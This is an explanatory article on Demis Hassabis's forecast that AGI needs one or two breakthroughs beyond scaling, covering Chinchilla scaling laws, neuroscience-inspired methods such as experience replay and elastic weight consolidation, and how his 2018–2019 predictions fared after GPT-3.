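# Demis Hassabis's claim that AGI needs "one or two more breakthroughs" beyond scaling

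## Background: Hassabis, DeepMind and what scaling means

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and ran it from 2010 to August 2026, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably take one or two more breakthroughs on top of scaling. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computing power while keeping its basic design.

Hassabis's forecast matters for predicting when AGI will arrive and who will build it. If scaling is enough, the date depends mainly on money, chips and electricity, and outsiders can estimate it from published trends. If AGI also needs a new idea, nobody can schedule that discovery, and the company with the most computers may not be the one that makes it. The forecast is of particular interest because Hassabis directed one of the world's largest scaling efforts, which produced Google's Gemini models.

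### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis grew up in north London. At 13 he ranked second in the world at chess for his age, and at 16 he was designing video games, including *Theme Park*, according to DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview by the mathematician Hannah Fry. He studied computer science at Cambridge, then did a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. He told Fry that he wanted to study something the brain does that AI researchers did not know how to build, so he chose memory and imagination. Scientists already knew that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, was critical for memory. His research showed that imagination depends on it too. Patients with hippocampal damage could neither recall the past nor picture a rich new scene, as Jennifer Aaker of Stanford's business school recounts in McDowell (2026). Memory and planning appear on his later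 lists of what AI systems lack.

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He told a Stanford audience in 2026 that the business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The lab's early systems learned games by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a reward. The most famous, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined neural networks that had learned to judge positions and moves with a search through possible future moves. Hassabis told the same audience that the older method for chess programs, hand-written rules plus brute-force search, had never worked for Go. The achievement he is best known for in AI therefore came from a change of method, which may explain some of his instincts about scaling.

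Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026). In April 2023 it merged the lab with its in-house AI research team to form Google DeepMind, put Hassabis in charge, and promised to back the new unit with Google's computing resources. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Since August 2026 he has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and he still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, according to a message to staff (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026).

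Large language models were not part of the original plan. At Stanford, Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years had been how well transformers worked for language. The transformer, which Google researchers invented, is the neural-network design behind most current language models. By his own account, Hassabis underestimated this method, as he had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in a real or simulated world. Once systems could do so, companies could scale language AI "with engineering and money".

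### What he means by AGI

Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI. When Kantrowitz raised the subject at Davos in January 2026, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis defined it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", stressing "all". He included the best work of the best people. The system would have to come up with an important conjecture, not just prove one, and be able to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies.

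Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done these things with ordinary brains. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. At a summit in New Delhi the next month, he said his definition "has never changed". Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that he also proposed an "Einstein Test", which involves training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity.

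Hassabis's forecast depends partly on how he defines AGI. Someone who would call a system AGI once it could do most office jobs might expect scaling to be enough, and still agree with him that scaling will not produce an Einstein. He also told Kantrowitz that the "general" in AGI means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain. A model that stops learning when its training ends falls short of that almost by definition.

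### Parameters, data and compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Its training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

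Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting the training tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Developers can use compute at three stages. Pre-training is a long run of next-token prediction over a huge body of data, and it produces a foundation model, such as Gemini, that people build many applications on. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning. At answer time, the model can work through many intermediate steps before it replies, which Hassabis calls "thinking". This uses more computation per answer but doesn't change the model's parameters. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind was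 still seeing gains from all three stages and from the way they fit together.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. One of the most influential came from DeepMind itself. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their results:

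L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, which is the average penalty the model incurs for giving too little probability to the token that came next. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, but never reach zero. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

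Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula to help decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. An earlier law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, favoured bigger models. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

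Later work corrected the constants in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper but supported its advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded its exponents too coarsely. The original constants implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which is consistent with Chinchilla's training.

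As a worked example, take a model of Chinchilla's size and multiply its compute by ten. If parameters and data share the increase equally, each grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That gives roughly 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The formula then predicts the following losses (the columns may not add up exactly, because of rounding):

| | 2022 constants: Chinchilla | 2022 constants: 10× compute | 2024 correction: Chinchilla | 2024 correction: 10× compute |
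|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.974 | 1.921 |

With the corrected constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 2.7%. The drop is small because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The part above the floor falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. In terms of uncertainty about the next token, the model goes from the equivalent of choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.8, when the best possible figure is about 6.2. A second tenfold increase in compute would again remove about a third of what remained, or 0.035, and each further tenfold increase would remove less.

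How much room is left depends on the floor, and researchers still disagree about where the floor is. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (March 2026) puts it at about 1.9 in a new fit to 217 of the smaller runs, but it used the same kind of reconstructed data, and the answer changed with the choice of error measure. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which still describes the Chinchilla method as widely used, is entirely about how hard such constants are to estimate. Developers also no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Developers overtrain small models like this deliberately because they are cheap to run.

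### What the law does not predict

The formula predicts a model's average error on text, called its loss, but not which abilities the model will have at a given loss. Gopher and Chinchilla show that models with similar losses can differ considerably in ability. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, a difference of 1.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics (32%, compared with 37%) and formal logic. The two models also differed in some details of training, so the loss may not account for all of these differences.

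People were not much better at predicting the scores. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 73 forecasters whose average prediction for the best MMLU score in June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla beat that score more than a year early.

The law also assumes a fixed model design. A better design can change the constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for designs that raise the exponents, so that loss falls faster with each increase in size or data. But the formula leaves out some of what Hassabis says is missing. L(N, D) describes a model at the end of pre-training and has no term for what the model could learn afterwards. Even a model that had reached the floor would only be a perfect predictor of text like its training text, and the formula doesn't show whether such a predictor could come up with general relativity.

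### Paying, necessary and sufficient

Arguments about scaling often conflate three claims. The first is that more parameters, data and compute continue to improve models. The second is that scaling is necessary, meaning that no system will reach AGI without a large model in it. The third and strongest, the pure scaling view, is that scaling is sufficient, meaning that known methods will reach AGI once scaled up enough, without any new fundamental idea.

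In the Davos interview, Hassabis said that scaling improves models and is necessary for AGI, but he doubted that it is sufficient. He told Kantrowitz that there was "plenty of headroom" in existing techniques. He granted "some truth" to the worry about running out of data. The supply of data does constrain the Chinchilla recipe, since by the 2022 estimates a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. Hassabis replied that developers had found ways to get more out of the data and designs they had.

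Hassabis was certain that large foundation models would be "the key component of the final AGI systems", and he rejected the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He was much less sure whether they would be enough on their own, which he said "remains to be seen". If pushed, he said, he would "probably" side with those who expect to need one or two big innovations.

Hassabis's confidence only loosely matches the evidence. Years of measurements support the claim that scaling improves performance. The claim that scaling is necessary is harder to support, because the success of large models does not show that other approaches would fail. He also doubts that scaling is sufficient, and he accurately presents this as a judgement.

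A lab may spend heavily on scaling even if it expects scaling alone to fall short of AGI, because it believes large models are a necessary part of AGI. Hassabis said that Google DeepMind could pursue both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force", and he called the depth of its research staff an advantage in doing so. That advantage is also a reason for some caution about his forecast, because Google DeepMind stands to gain if new ideas turn out to matter.

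It is hard to say where scaling stops and a breakthrough begins. Hassabis told Kantrowitz, "When I say scaling up, that also involves innovation, by the way." By that definition, a series of improvements to pre-training would still count as scaling, and only an advance on the order of the transformer or AlphaGo would count as a breakthrough. Many advances could fall between the two, so two people could watch the same system reach AGI and disagree about whether Hassabis had been right.

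## The 2017 paper that made neuroscience a source of algorithms

In 2017 Hassabis expected many of AI's missing ideas to come from research on the brain. He and three DeepMind colleagues, who also held university posts in neuroscience or psychology, made this case in the journal *Neuron* that July. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work. The human brain is the only proof that any design works, so Hassabis and his colleagues thought AI researchers should study it.

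On that premise, the hard part is the design. Hassabis and colleagues did not consider whether making an existing network much larger might alone produce the missing abilities.

### Inspiration and validation

Hassabis and colleagues saw two uses for neuroscience in AI research, inspiration and validation. Researchers can take inspiration from a mechanism the brain relies on and build an algorithm that does something similar. Neuroscience can also validate an existing algorithm. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses something like it, that is evidence the algorithm could be part of a general intelligence. This helps a lab decide what to work on, because an algorithm that performs badly but is central to how the brain works is probably worth more engineering.

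When Hannah Fry interviewed him for DeepMind's podcast in September 2019, Hassabis used reinforcement learning as his example of validation. He said it came from engineering and operations research, and that scientists discovered in the 1990s that the brain does it too. The discovery concerned temporal-difference learning, in which a program estimates how good a position in a game is, estimates again a moment later, and uses the difference to correct the first estimate. This lets it learn without waiting for the game to end. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain produce a signal very like this difference.

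The 2017 review gives another history, in which reinforcement learning grew out of research on animal learning. That version has support too. Sutton and Barto, who developed temporal-difference learning, drew directly on Pavlovian conditioning, according to *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, a recorded talk from CBMM, an MIT research centre. So the same method can count as inspiration or as validation, depending on which part of its history one tells. The review also defines neuroscience "in the widest possible sense", including psychology, which helps its case.

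Validating an algorithm by finding it in the brain shows that a general intelligence can contain it, but not that every general intelligence must. Failing to find an algorithm there is little reason to reject it, and Hassabis and his colleagues accepted this, writing that for engineers "what works is ultimately all that matters". Backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each connection in a network with many layers, is the foundation of deep learning, yet for years researchers thought the brain could not do it.

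Hassabis also rejected copying the brain neuron by neuron. He told Fry that silicon and carbon have different strengths and weaknesses, so there is no reason to expect the same details to suit both. The review explains this with three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: a system's goal, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Hassabis wanted to learn from the first two and mostly ignore the third. For example, a computer can store an exact copy of a picture, so a program that revisits its memories doesn't need to imitate how neurons store them.

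### Experience replay

DeepMind's first well-known system, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The network takes in the last few frames and estimates, for each joystick action, how much reward will follow. It learns roughly as follows:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one.
2. It stores the experience: the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen.
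3. Every few steps, it draws a batch of old experiences at random from the store. One later DeepMind version drew 32 at a time from a store of 500,000.
4. For each one, it compares its estimate with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and adjusts its parameters to narrow the gap. Here r is the reward it received, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any action on the next screen. The discount γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

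Steps 2 and 3 are experience replay. Without them, the network would train on frames in the order they arrived. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and training on a long run of similar examples makes learning unstable. Random draws from the store mix old situations with new ones and let the network learn from the same experience many times.

Hassabis and colleagues wrote that a theory of memory had "directly inspired" DQN's replay method. According to the theory, the hippocampus records a new event after a single exposure. During sleep and rest, the brain replays the event, and the neocortex, which learns more slowly, gradually absorbs it. Hassabis and colleagues called DQN's store "a very primitive hippocampus". Hassabis told Y Combinator in April 2026 that DeepMind had "sort of borrowed" replay from neuroscience.

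The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before the best-known statement of the memory theory. DeepMind's team may well have had the hippocampus in mind when they built DQN, but Lin had already arrived at replay without it. The theory also owed something to AI. According to the review, its originators wanted to solve a problem that researchers had found in artificial networks, which lose one skill while learning another.

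### Elastic weight consolidation

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during new learning. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the parameters on its connections. If it learns task A and then trains only on task B, the training adjusts the weights to suit B, and its skill at A can disappear abruptly. Replay can prevent this, but the system then has to keep and rehearse data from every task it has learned, so the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks.

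Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried to protect old skills without storing old data. Hassabis was one of the fourteen authors, and a journal version followed in 2017. Experiments on mice inspired the team's method. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons strengthen, and the small spines on which they sit get bigger. The bigger spines survive later learning and can last for months. When experimenters erased them, the mouse forgot the skill.

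Their algorithm, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), similarly makes the important weights harder to change. After learning A, the network learns B by minimising this quantity:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the loss on task B alone, for a set of weights θ. It pulls the weights towards whatever suits B.
- θ*_A,ᵢ is the value that weight i had at the end of training on A. The squared difference grows as the weight moves away from that value, like the tension in a spring.
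- Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring. It estimates how much performance on A depends on weight i, using a statistical measure called Fisher information.
- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

Suppose a weight θ is 0 after training on task A, and task B's loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. If λ is 1, the total loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + F). A weight that matters a lot to A, with F = 9, moves only to 0.1, while one that hardly matters, with F = 0.1, moves to about 0.91. The network therefore does most of its new learning with weights that matter little to A.

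The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the network needs to retain about A is therefore in p(θ | A), the probability of each possible set of weights given A's data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower where F is larger. The spring comes from taking the logarithm of each bell curve, which gives a squared distance.

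They first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed pattern, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. Holding every weight equally close to its old value preserved more of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in its error rate, whereas earlier methods had handled two tasks at most.

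The Atari test was harder. Agents played ten games in a random order, returning to each several times. Each game was worth at most 1 point, awarded for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, although it did worse than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The agent also had other help, including a separate replay store for each game it recognised and a few parameters reserved for each game.

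Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for the weak point in EWC by adding random noise to a trained agent's weights. The noise lowered the agent's score less when they concentrated it on weights with a low F, so F did indicate which weights mattered less. But noise that should have had no effect according to F still lowered the score. They concluded that EWC underestimated the importance of some weights and treated them as safe to change.

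The *Neuron* review went further, crediting EWC with "continual learning at large scale", meaning the ability to learn and retain new things without losing old knowledge. That was too generous a description of results on ten Atari games. In 2018 the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár argued that EWC's penalty for three or more tasks did not follow from the Bayesian derivation and could count early tasks twice. The original team replied that the method worked in practice. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, called EWC promising but judged its theory and wider usefulness unresolved. In 2025 Loke, Quadri and colleagues published a replication under the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting while slightly impairing new learning, but they too used variants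 of the digit task. Neuroscience did inspire a new algorithm, but the algorithm did not give AI continual learning, which Hassabis still listed as a gap in 2026.

### The abilities the review called missing

Hassabis and colleagues named four areas in which AI fell short of people and neuroscience might help:

- **Understanding the physical world.** Human infants already have basic concepts of space, number and objects, which most AI systems of the time lacked.
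- **Learning efficiently.** People can recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once.
- **Transferring knowledge.** Someone who can drive one car can usually manage an unfamiliar one.
- **Imagining and planning.** DQN mostly reacted to what was on the screen, whereas people simulate possible futures and plan at several levels of detail at once.

They added that catastrophic forgetting remained a significant challenge despite EWC. They suggested that the hardest problem was perhaps building an agent that plans hierarchically, is truly creative and solves problems that defeat the human mind. Most of this is similar to what Hassabis says in more recent interviews, so he has been fairly consistent about what is missing.

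However, neuroscience had no algorithm to offer for some of these abilities. The review acknowledges that nobody knew how people achieve high-level transfer, and that neuroscientists had hardly explored the question. The brain showed that the ability was possible, but AI researchers would have to find a method themselves or wait for neuroscientists to find one. The review also says that neuroscience had rarely given AI a finished solution, and had more often helped "in a subtler way", by raising questions and suggesting where to look.

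### How much neuroscience contributed

The biggest advance of the following years was the transformer, which dates from June 2017, a month before the *Neuron* review came out. It has a distant connection to neuroscience through attention, the operation that lets the model weigh which parts of a text bear on the next word. Hassabis and colleagues discussed earlier attention methods and traced them partly to research on how primates look at a scene, focusing on one region after another. But *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter, describes transformers as notably un-brain-like because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. The gains from scaling them owe even less to neuroscience, which contributed nothing to the Chinchilla formula.

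AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning, which has roots in animal psychology, with a method for looking ahead called Monte Carlo tree search. Hassabis told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024 that human brains are not built for that kind of search. Strong human players examine far fewer positions because their understanding of the game is better.

In the same interview, Hassabis said that large models were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient. He also said that neuroscience had inspired much of the thinking behind modern AI "at least in a soft way", by giving researchers a direction rather than specific algorithms to copy. His examples were reinforcement learning combined with deep learning, experience replay and attention, and he said most of this influence came early in the new wave of AI. He still hoped to learn from the brain about planning, and about how people build the rich mental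 simulations they plan with.

He also told Patel that he had been wrong about what AI would need to form concepts and abstractions. Five or more years earlier, he would have said that it might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps a more brain-like one, but large models seemed to have learned them implicitly. This is important evidence about his later forecasts, because scaling did something he had thought might require a new idea. He added that neat, explicit concepts might still need a breakthrough.

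Some researchers think even the soft version gives the brain too much credit. Gershman's *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) examined the historical claims and concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". Summerfield, who co-wrote the *Neuron* review, said on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 159 Chris Summerfield*) that AI researchers, particularly newer ones, doubt that their field ever learned anything from the brain, which he found a bit weird.

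The blunt version is hard to defend because artificial neural networks go back to a 1943 attempt by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to describe the nervous system, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. Gershman's version is much closer to what Hassabis says now. Both describe loose inspiration from neuroscience and differ mainly over how much it mattered. That is hard to settle because it depends on what AI researchers would have invented without it, though the cases of replay and the transformer suggest they would have done quite well.

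Defenders of neuroscience mostly answer by pointing to what AI still does badly. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors included Botvinick and Yann LeCun, called for investment in basic research on the overlap between the two fields. In an interview published by The Transmitter (2024), Anthony Zador pointed to evolution and development as guides to learning from less data, and to the brief electrical spikes of real neurons as a way to save energy. Adam Marblestone, a former member of DeepMind's neuroscience team, argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone* that researchers have focused on the brain's architecture, when its advantage lies in its reward functions, which determine what it learns to pursue.

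These replies identify real differences between brains and machines, but they are predictions. The brain proves that learning from little data is possible, but engineers may find another way to do it before neuroscientists work out how the brain does it. Engineers recently built language models, for example, before neuroscientists had worked out how the brain processes language.

### Sleep as a guide to continual learning

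Hassabis still thinks the brain may show how AI systems could keep learning after their release. In April 2026 Harry Stebbings, the host of 20VC, asked him why they don't already do so, in the episode *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*. Hassabis replied that nobody had worked out how to add new knowledge to a system that had taken months to train. According to a transcript on the site Versolexis, he said the brain does this "very elegantly", probably through processes such as sleep, when it replays the day's memories and combines some of the information with existing knowledge. He had thought "for a while" that AI might need something similar.

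This is the theory of memory behind his account of experience replay, applied to a harder problem. DQN replayed its memories to learn a game from scratch. A language model would have to absorb new facts while keeping everything it learned from trillions of tokens, and it would need some way to select which new information to keep. Hassabis offered the analogy as a possible direction but did not propose an algorithm. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* tried to supply one, describing a "sleep" phase for language models.

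## 2018 and 2019: deep learning and "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs"

In a talk at The Economist's Innovation Summit in London on 20 September 2018, Hassabis estimated how many ideas AI still lacked. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, lists him among the speakers. Nick Heath covered the talk for the technology site TechRepublic, and VSoft Systems' *Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis* (2018) reposted his article five days later.

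Deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, had produced most of AI's recent successes. Hassabis called it "an amazing technology" but "definitely not enough to solve AI, by a long shot". He regarded it as one component, and thought general AI would take perhaps "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it.

Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quotes the same numbers and credits Heath. A blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Google DeepMind* (2018), gives "two dozen, dozen or half-a-dozen". The post alters Heath's article throughout, for example by adding "nature is quantum" to a remark about the brain, so its figure of two dozen has no value as evidence.

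### What counted as one breakthrough

Hassabis was comparing each missing breakthrough to deep learning as a whole, while the transformer, one of his later examples of a breakthrough, is a single design within deep learning. If he meant the comparison literally, his 2018 forecast differed from "one or two" in the size of the breakthroughs as well as their number. But he was speaking on stage, gave a range as wide as six to twelve, and didn't list the breakthroughs he had in mind.

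His comparison of deep learning with the brain may explain why he expected so many breakthroughs. He likened deep learning to the sensory cortices, which process sight and sound. Other regions have different functions, such as memory of events in the hippocampus and control in the prefrontal cortex. By this comparison, deep learning supplies one faculty, and several others are still to come.

DeepMind organised much of its research this way. *DeepMind's work in 2016* (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017) reported separate advances in generating sound, storing structured information and learning faster. In December 2018 Hassabis told VentureBeat that the lab had "a kind of neuroscience roadmap" of the abilities a human-level system would need. He named eight: transfer learning, conceptual knowledge, perhaps creativity, imagining future scenarios, counterfactuals, planning, language and symbolic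 reasoning. Eight is within the range of six to twelve he gave in London, so that figure may have been a rough count of abilities, although he never said that each would need its own breakthrough.

### The gaps he named

In *Architects of Intelligence*, the futurist Ford (2018) asked Hassabis what stood in the way of human-level AI. Hassabis described milestones but did not say how many breakthroughs were needed. Ford interviewed people between February and August 2018 and let them revise their edited transcripts, so Hassabis's answers are probably more considered than his remark in London.

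For Hassabis, the biggest milestones were abstract concepts and transfer learning (using knowledge from one domain in another), which the 2017 review had also listed. He also wanted better language understanding, and systems that could manipulate symbols as older, hand-written programs did, but with the new learning methods. "We're a long way from all of those," he told Ford.

Heath reported that DeepMind was trying to reduce the amount of data its systems needed. According to VentureBeat, AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also played chess and the Japanese game shogi, needed about 700,000 training steps of 4,096 board positions each, or some 2.9 billion positions, to beat people. Hassabis said that people learn a new video game much faster because they can quickly tell which shapes on the screen to chase and which to avoid.

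He gave a similar list at MIT in March 2019, in a talk that CBMM (2019) announced as "Self-Learning Systems". According to *The 55-Slide Deck That Predicted AlphaFold, LLMs, and the Next Decade* (Dominguez, 2026), the slides named five open problems: unsupervised learning, memory, transfer, planning based on imagination, and language.

In September 2019 Hannah Fry asked Hassabis on DeepMind's podcast how he would know when AGI had arrived. He said he was waiting for an AI system to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, converse naturally, and learn abstract concepts, abilities "that we're nowhere near yet". He defined human-level AGI as a system that could do "pretty much" the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as people. That is close to his 2026 definition, though he did not yet require it to match the best work of the best people.

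### What he thought about scale

Hassabis told Ford it seemed that "reinforcement learning is sufficient once you scale it up enough". By scaling he meant getting the method to work on large problems at all, so the remark doesn't express the pure scaling view. Scaling in this sense had already taken one new idea, which was to combine reinforcement learning with deep learning. Until DeepMind did that, reinforcement learning had worked only on toy problems. Hassabis added that many of the remaining technical challenges were unsolved.

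Ford objected that children seem to learn language mostly by observation, without practising for a reward. Hassabis agreed that children learn in several ways and said AI would need all of them. To explain how these methods might fit together, he suggested that the brain may treat new information as a reward in itself, in which case reinforcement learning could guide even apparently aimless play. His suggestion did not involve training a much larger network on text.

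He had come closer to that idea in a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015). He said that really powerful AI would have to learn from unstructured data and find the structure for itself. He thought reinforcement learning was equally important. Language models later learned in much the way he described, from raw, unlabelled text.

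Hassabis also made a good guess about timing. In March 2016 he told Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that he expected a big step change in phone assistants in perhaps four or five years or more. He called the existing ones "extremely brittle" because they failed whenever a user strayed from what programmers had prepared for, and he thought the improvement would come from replacing hand-written responses with learning. He knew that computing power mattered too, and said DeepMind could not have built AlphaGo so quickly without Google's hardware.

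### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, twenty months after the London summit and eight months after the podcast. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, but 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many. Tom Brown and his colleagues trained it to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text.

They then gave it new tasks without further training. For example, to get a translation, they could write a few English phrases with their French equivalents, add one more English phrase, and let the model continue the text. The examples affected its answer without changing its parameters. Given different examples, the same model could answer trivia questions or do arithmetic.

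GPT-3's arithmetic results showed most clearly what increasing the model's size could and could not do. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the full model was almost always right. But the full model added five-digit numbers correctly only about one time in ten. Carrying digits works for numbers of any length, so GPT-3 had not reliably learned that procedure.

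Dominguez gives the five problems on Hassabis's slides too much credit by calling them "the exact research agenda" behind ChatGPT and its rivals. OpenAI built GPT-3 by training one network on one task, not by solving memory, then transfer, then planning, and the network improved at several of the listed problems together.

### What became of each gap

The language gap closed most completely. By 2026 people routinely held long conversations with AI systems, which Hassabis had said in 2019 were nowhere near. Most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from scaling, and post-training then turned models that continued a text into ones that answered questions. The transformer was also essential, but it was already fifteen months old by the London summit. If it counts as a breakthrough, one of the ideas Hassabis was waiting for already existed, though nobody yet knew how much it could do.

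The path to language in AI also differed from the one he had described. In London he asked whether DeepMind could "build out from our perception" to high-level thinking, adding language to systems that did not yet have it, whereas GPT-3 was trained on language from the start.

Abstract concepts also seem to have come largely from scaling, as Hassabis conceded in 2024. The evidence is less direct than it is for language, because researchers mostly infer a model's concepts from its behaviour. That behaviour can be inconsistent, since a model can use an idea correctly in one question and misuse it in the next.

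Progress in symbolic reasoning took more than larger models. Developers got models to write out intermediate steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward chains of steps that led to correct answers. DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, applied AlphaZero's training method to proofs that a computer could check. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These methods changed how developers trained large models and how the models used computation, so a believer in pure scaling could call them refinements of existing methods. Hassabis could reply that they brought back the reinforcement learning that DeepMind had bet on.

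The proofs are also relevant to his hope for a Nobel-level discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but some of the problems were at least as hard as making such a discovery. By 2026, though, proofs alone did not meet his standard for AGI.

Transfer is harder to judge. AlphaZero had to train separately for each game, whereas a single language model can translate, write programs and explain a contract. But the model's training data contain examples of all three, so its success may come more from wide coverage than from an ability to apply knowledge in an unfamiliar domain. Eighteen months after GPT-3, DeepMind (2021) still listed transfer, causality and efficient learning among the unsolved problems of AGI in a company post. The uneven performance that Hassabis calls jagged intelligence suggests that the problem of transfer is only partly solved.

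Language models still need far more data than people do, at least during training. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 146 million. GPT-3 trained on roughly 2,000 times that amount, and the small LLaMA-3 model, with its 15 trillion tokens, on roughly 100,000 times. Large models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which is the kind of efficiency Hassabis wanted, but they do not retain what they learned once the prompt is gone.

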